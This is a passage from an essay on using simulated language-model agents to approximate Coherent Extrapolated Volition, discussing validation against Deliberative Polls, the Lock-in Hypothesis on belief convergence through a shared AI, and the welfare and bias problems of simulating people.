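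Researchers could at least detect the second fault by keeping the same members and running them on a different language model. If this moved the forest result by 20 points, while changing any member's starting view moved it by 2, the choice of model would be affecting the result far more than any member's views. Giving the more capable members a bigger model might also change their opinions, so it would be better to give everyone the same model and let the more capable members think for longer before they speak.

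*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) recommends checking simulated groups against experiments with human groups, because agents respond to one another, so their errors can compound instead of averaging out. A sensible first step would be to simulate the Deliberative Polls. If the simulated participants reached agreement where the real ones kept most of their differences, there would be little point in using the same models to study CEV.

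### When everyone learns from the same machine

A shared AI can also make opinions converge without favouring any of its users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until a population is stuck with a false view.

In their mathematical model, each person keeps making independent measurements of some unknown quantity. An AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result. People treat the announcement as new evidence, although it already includes what they told the AI, so they count their own beliefs twice. Everyone is certain to miss the truth if

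(number of people) × (AI's trust in people) × (people's trust in the AI) > 1

where a trust of 1 means giving someone's stated belief as much weight as your own, and 0 means ignoring it. For 100 people, a trust of 0.095 in both directions gives about 0.9, and the group finds the truth. A trust of 0.105 gives about 1.1, and the group becomes confident of something false. Few researchers could justify choosing one of those numbers over the other, which again makes the result depend heavily on an assumption. (The threshold is also less alarming for large populations than it looks, because people may trust a summary of millions of opinions less than a conversation with a few friends.)

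The people in this model are interchangeable, so none of them dominates the others. A group can therefore become locked in even when its members have equal influence. Hiding who holds each view wouldn't prevent this, but the AI could prevent it by keeping track of which beliefs it had already helped to shape.

Qiu and colleagues also tried the idea with 100 language-model agents, who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that in fact summarised the agents' own views. On all four topics, the agents' opinions became much less varied over the rounds and ended near one extreme. The same small model played the agents and the authority, so some of this shift may have come from the model's biases or its tendency to agree. Running the agents without the authority would help separate these causes.

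Their evidence from real life is mixed. In records of 167,062 people using ChatGPT through another website, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. Declines tended to speed up when a new version of the model arrived. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. They regard the evidence as preliminary.

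### What no simulation can settle

Even a simulation that passed all these checks might not reveal what anyone would want. Researchers can compare a digital twin's answers with those its human counterpart gives two weeks later, but they can't compare a simulated Fred with a real Fred who has thought for fifty years at superhuman speed. They could show today's Fred the simulated conclusion and the reasons for it. His agreement would be good evidence if the distance were short, but at long distance he wouldn't understand the conclusion, so they would learn very little from his reaction.

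Yudkowsky wanted to define extrapolation so precisely that its result would be a simple fact that an AI could estimate. But he warned that someone could use the word "extrapolation" for a process that replaces a person, Fred, with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. A perfect simulation of that process would be accurate but useless. Better computers won't settle whether a particular upgrade leaves Fred's values intact, because that is a philosophical question.

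A sufficiently faithful simulation of a person might itself be a person. Some philosophers take the possibility of AI wellbeing seriously, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) treats language models equipped to remember, reflect and plan as the strongest case among existing systems. The full version of the test would create 72 million simulated members, and its controls would require many of them to live through much the same discussion repeatedly. This is hardly a concern if each member is a single number, but it becomes more serious as the members become realistic enough to make the results useful.

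Yudkowsky thought that banning conscious simulations might limit how accurately an AI could predict individuals. He worried that the ban could also bias the extrapolation, or stop it from working out what people would decide about some moral questions, including which simulations count as conscious.

The bias might affect some people more than others. A rough model might predict Ben well if his views were typical of people like him. If Chloe's outlook came from a bereavement or a religious experience that the AI couldn't model in detail, the AI might replace her views with the average for people of her age and background. Chloe's vote would still count as much as Ben's, but her starting preferences would have less influence on how the AI cast it.
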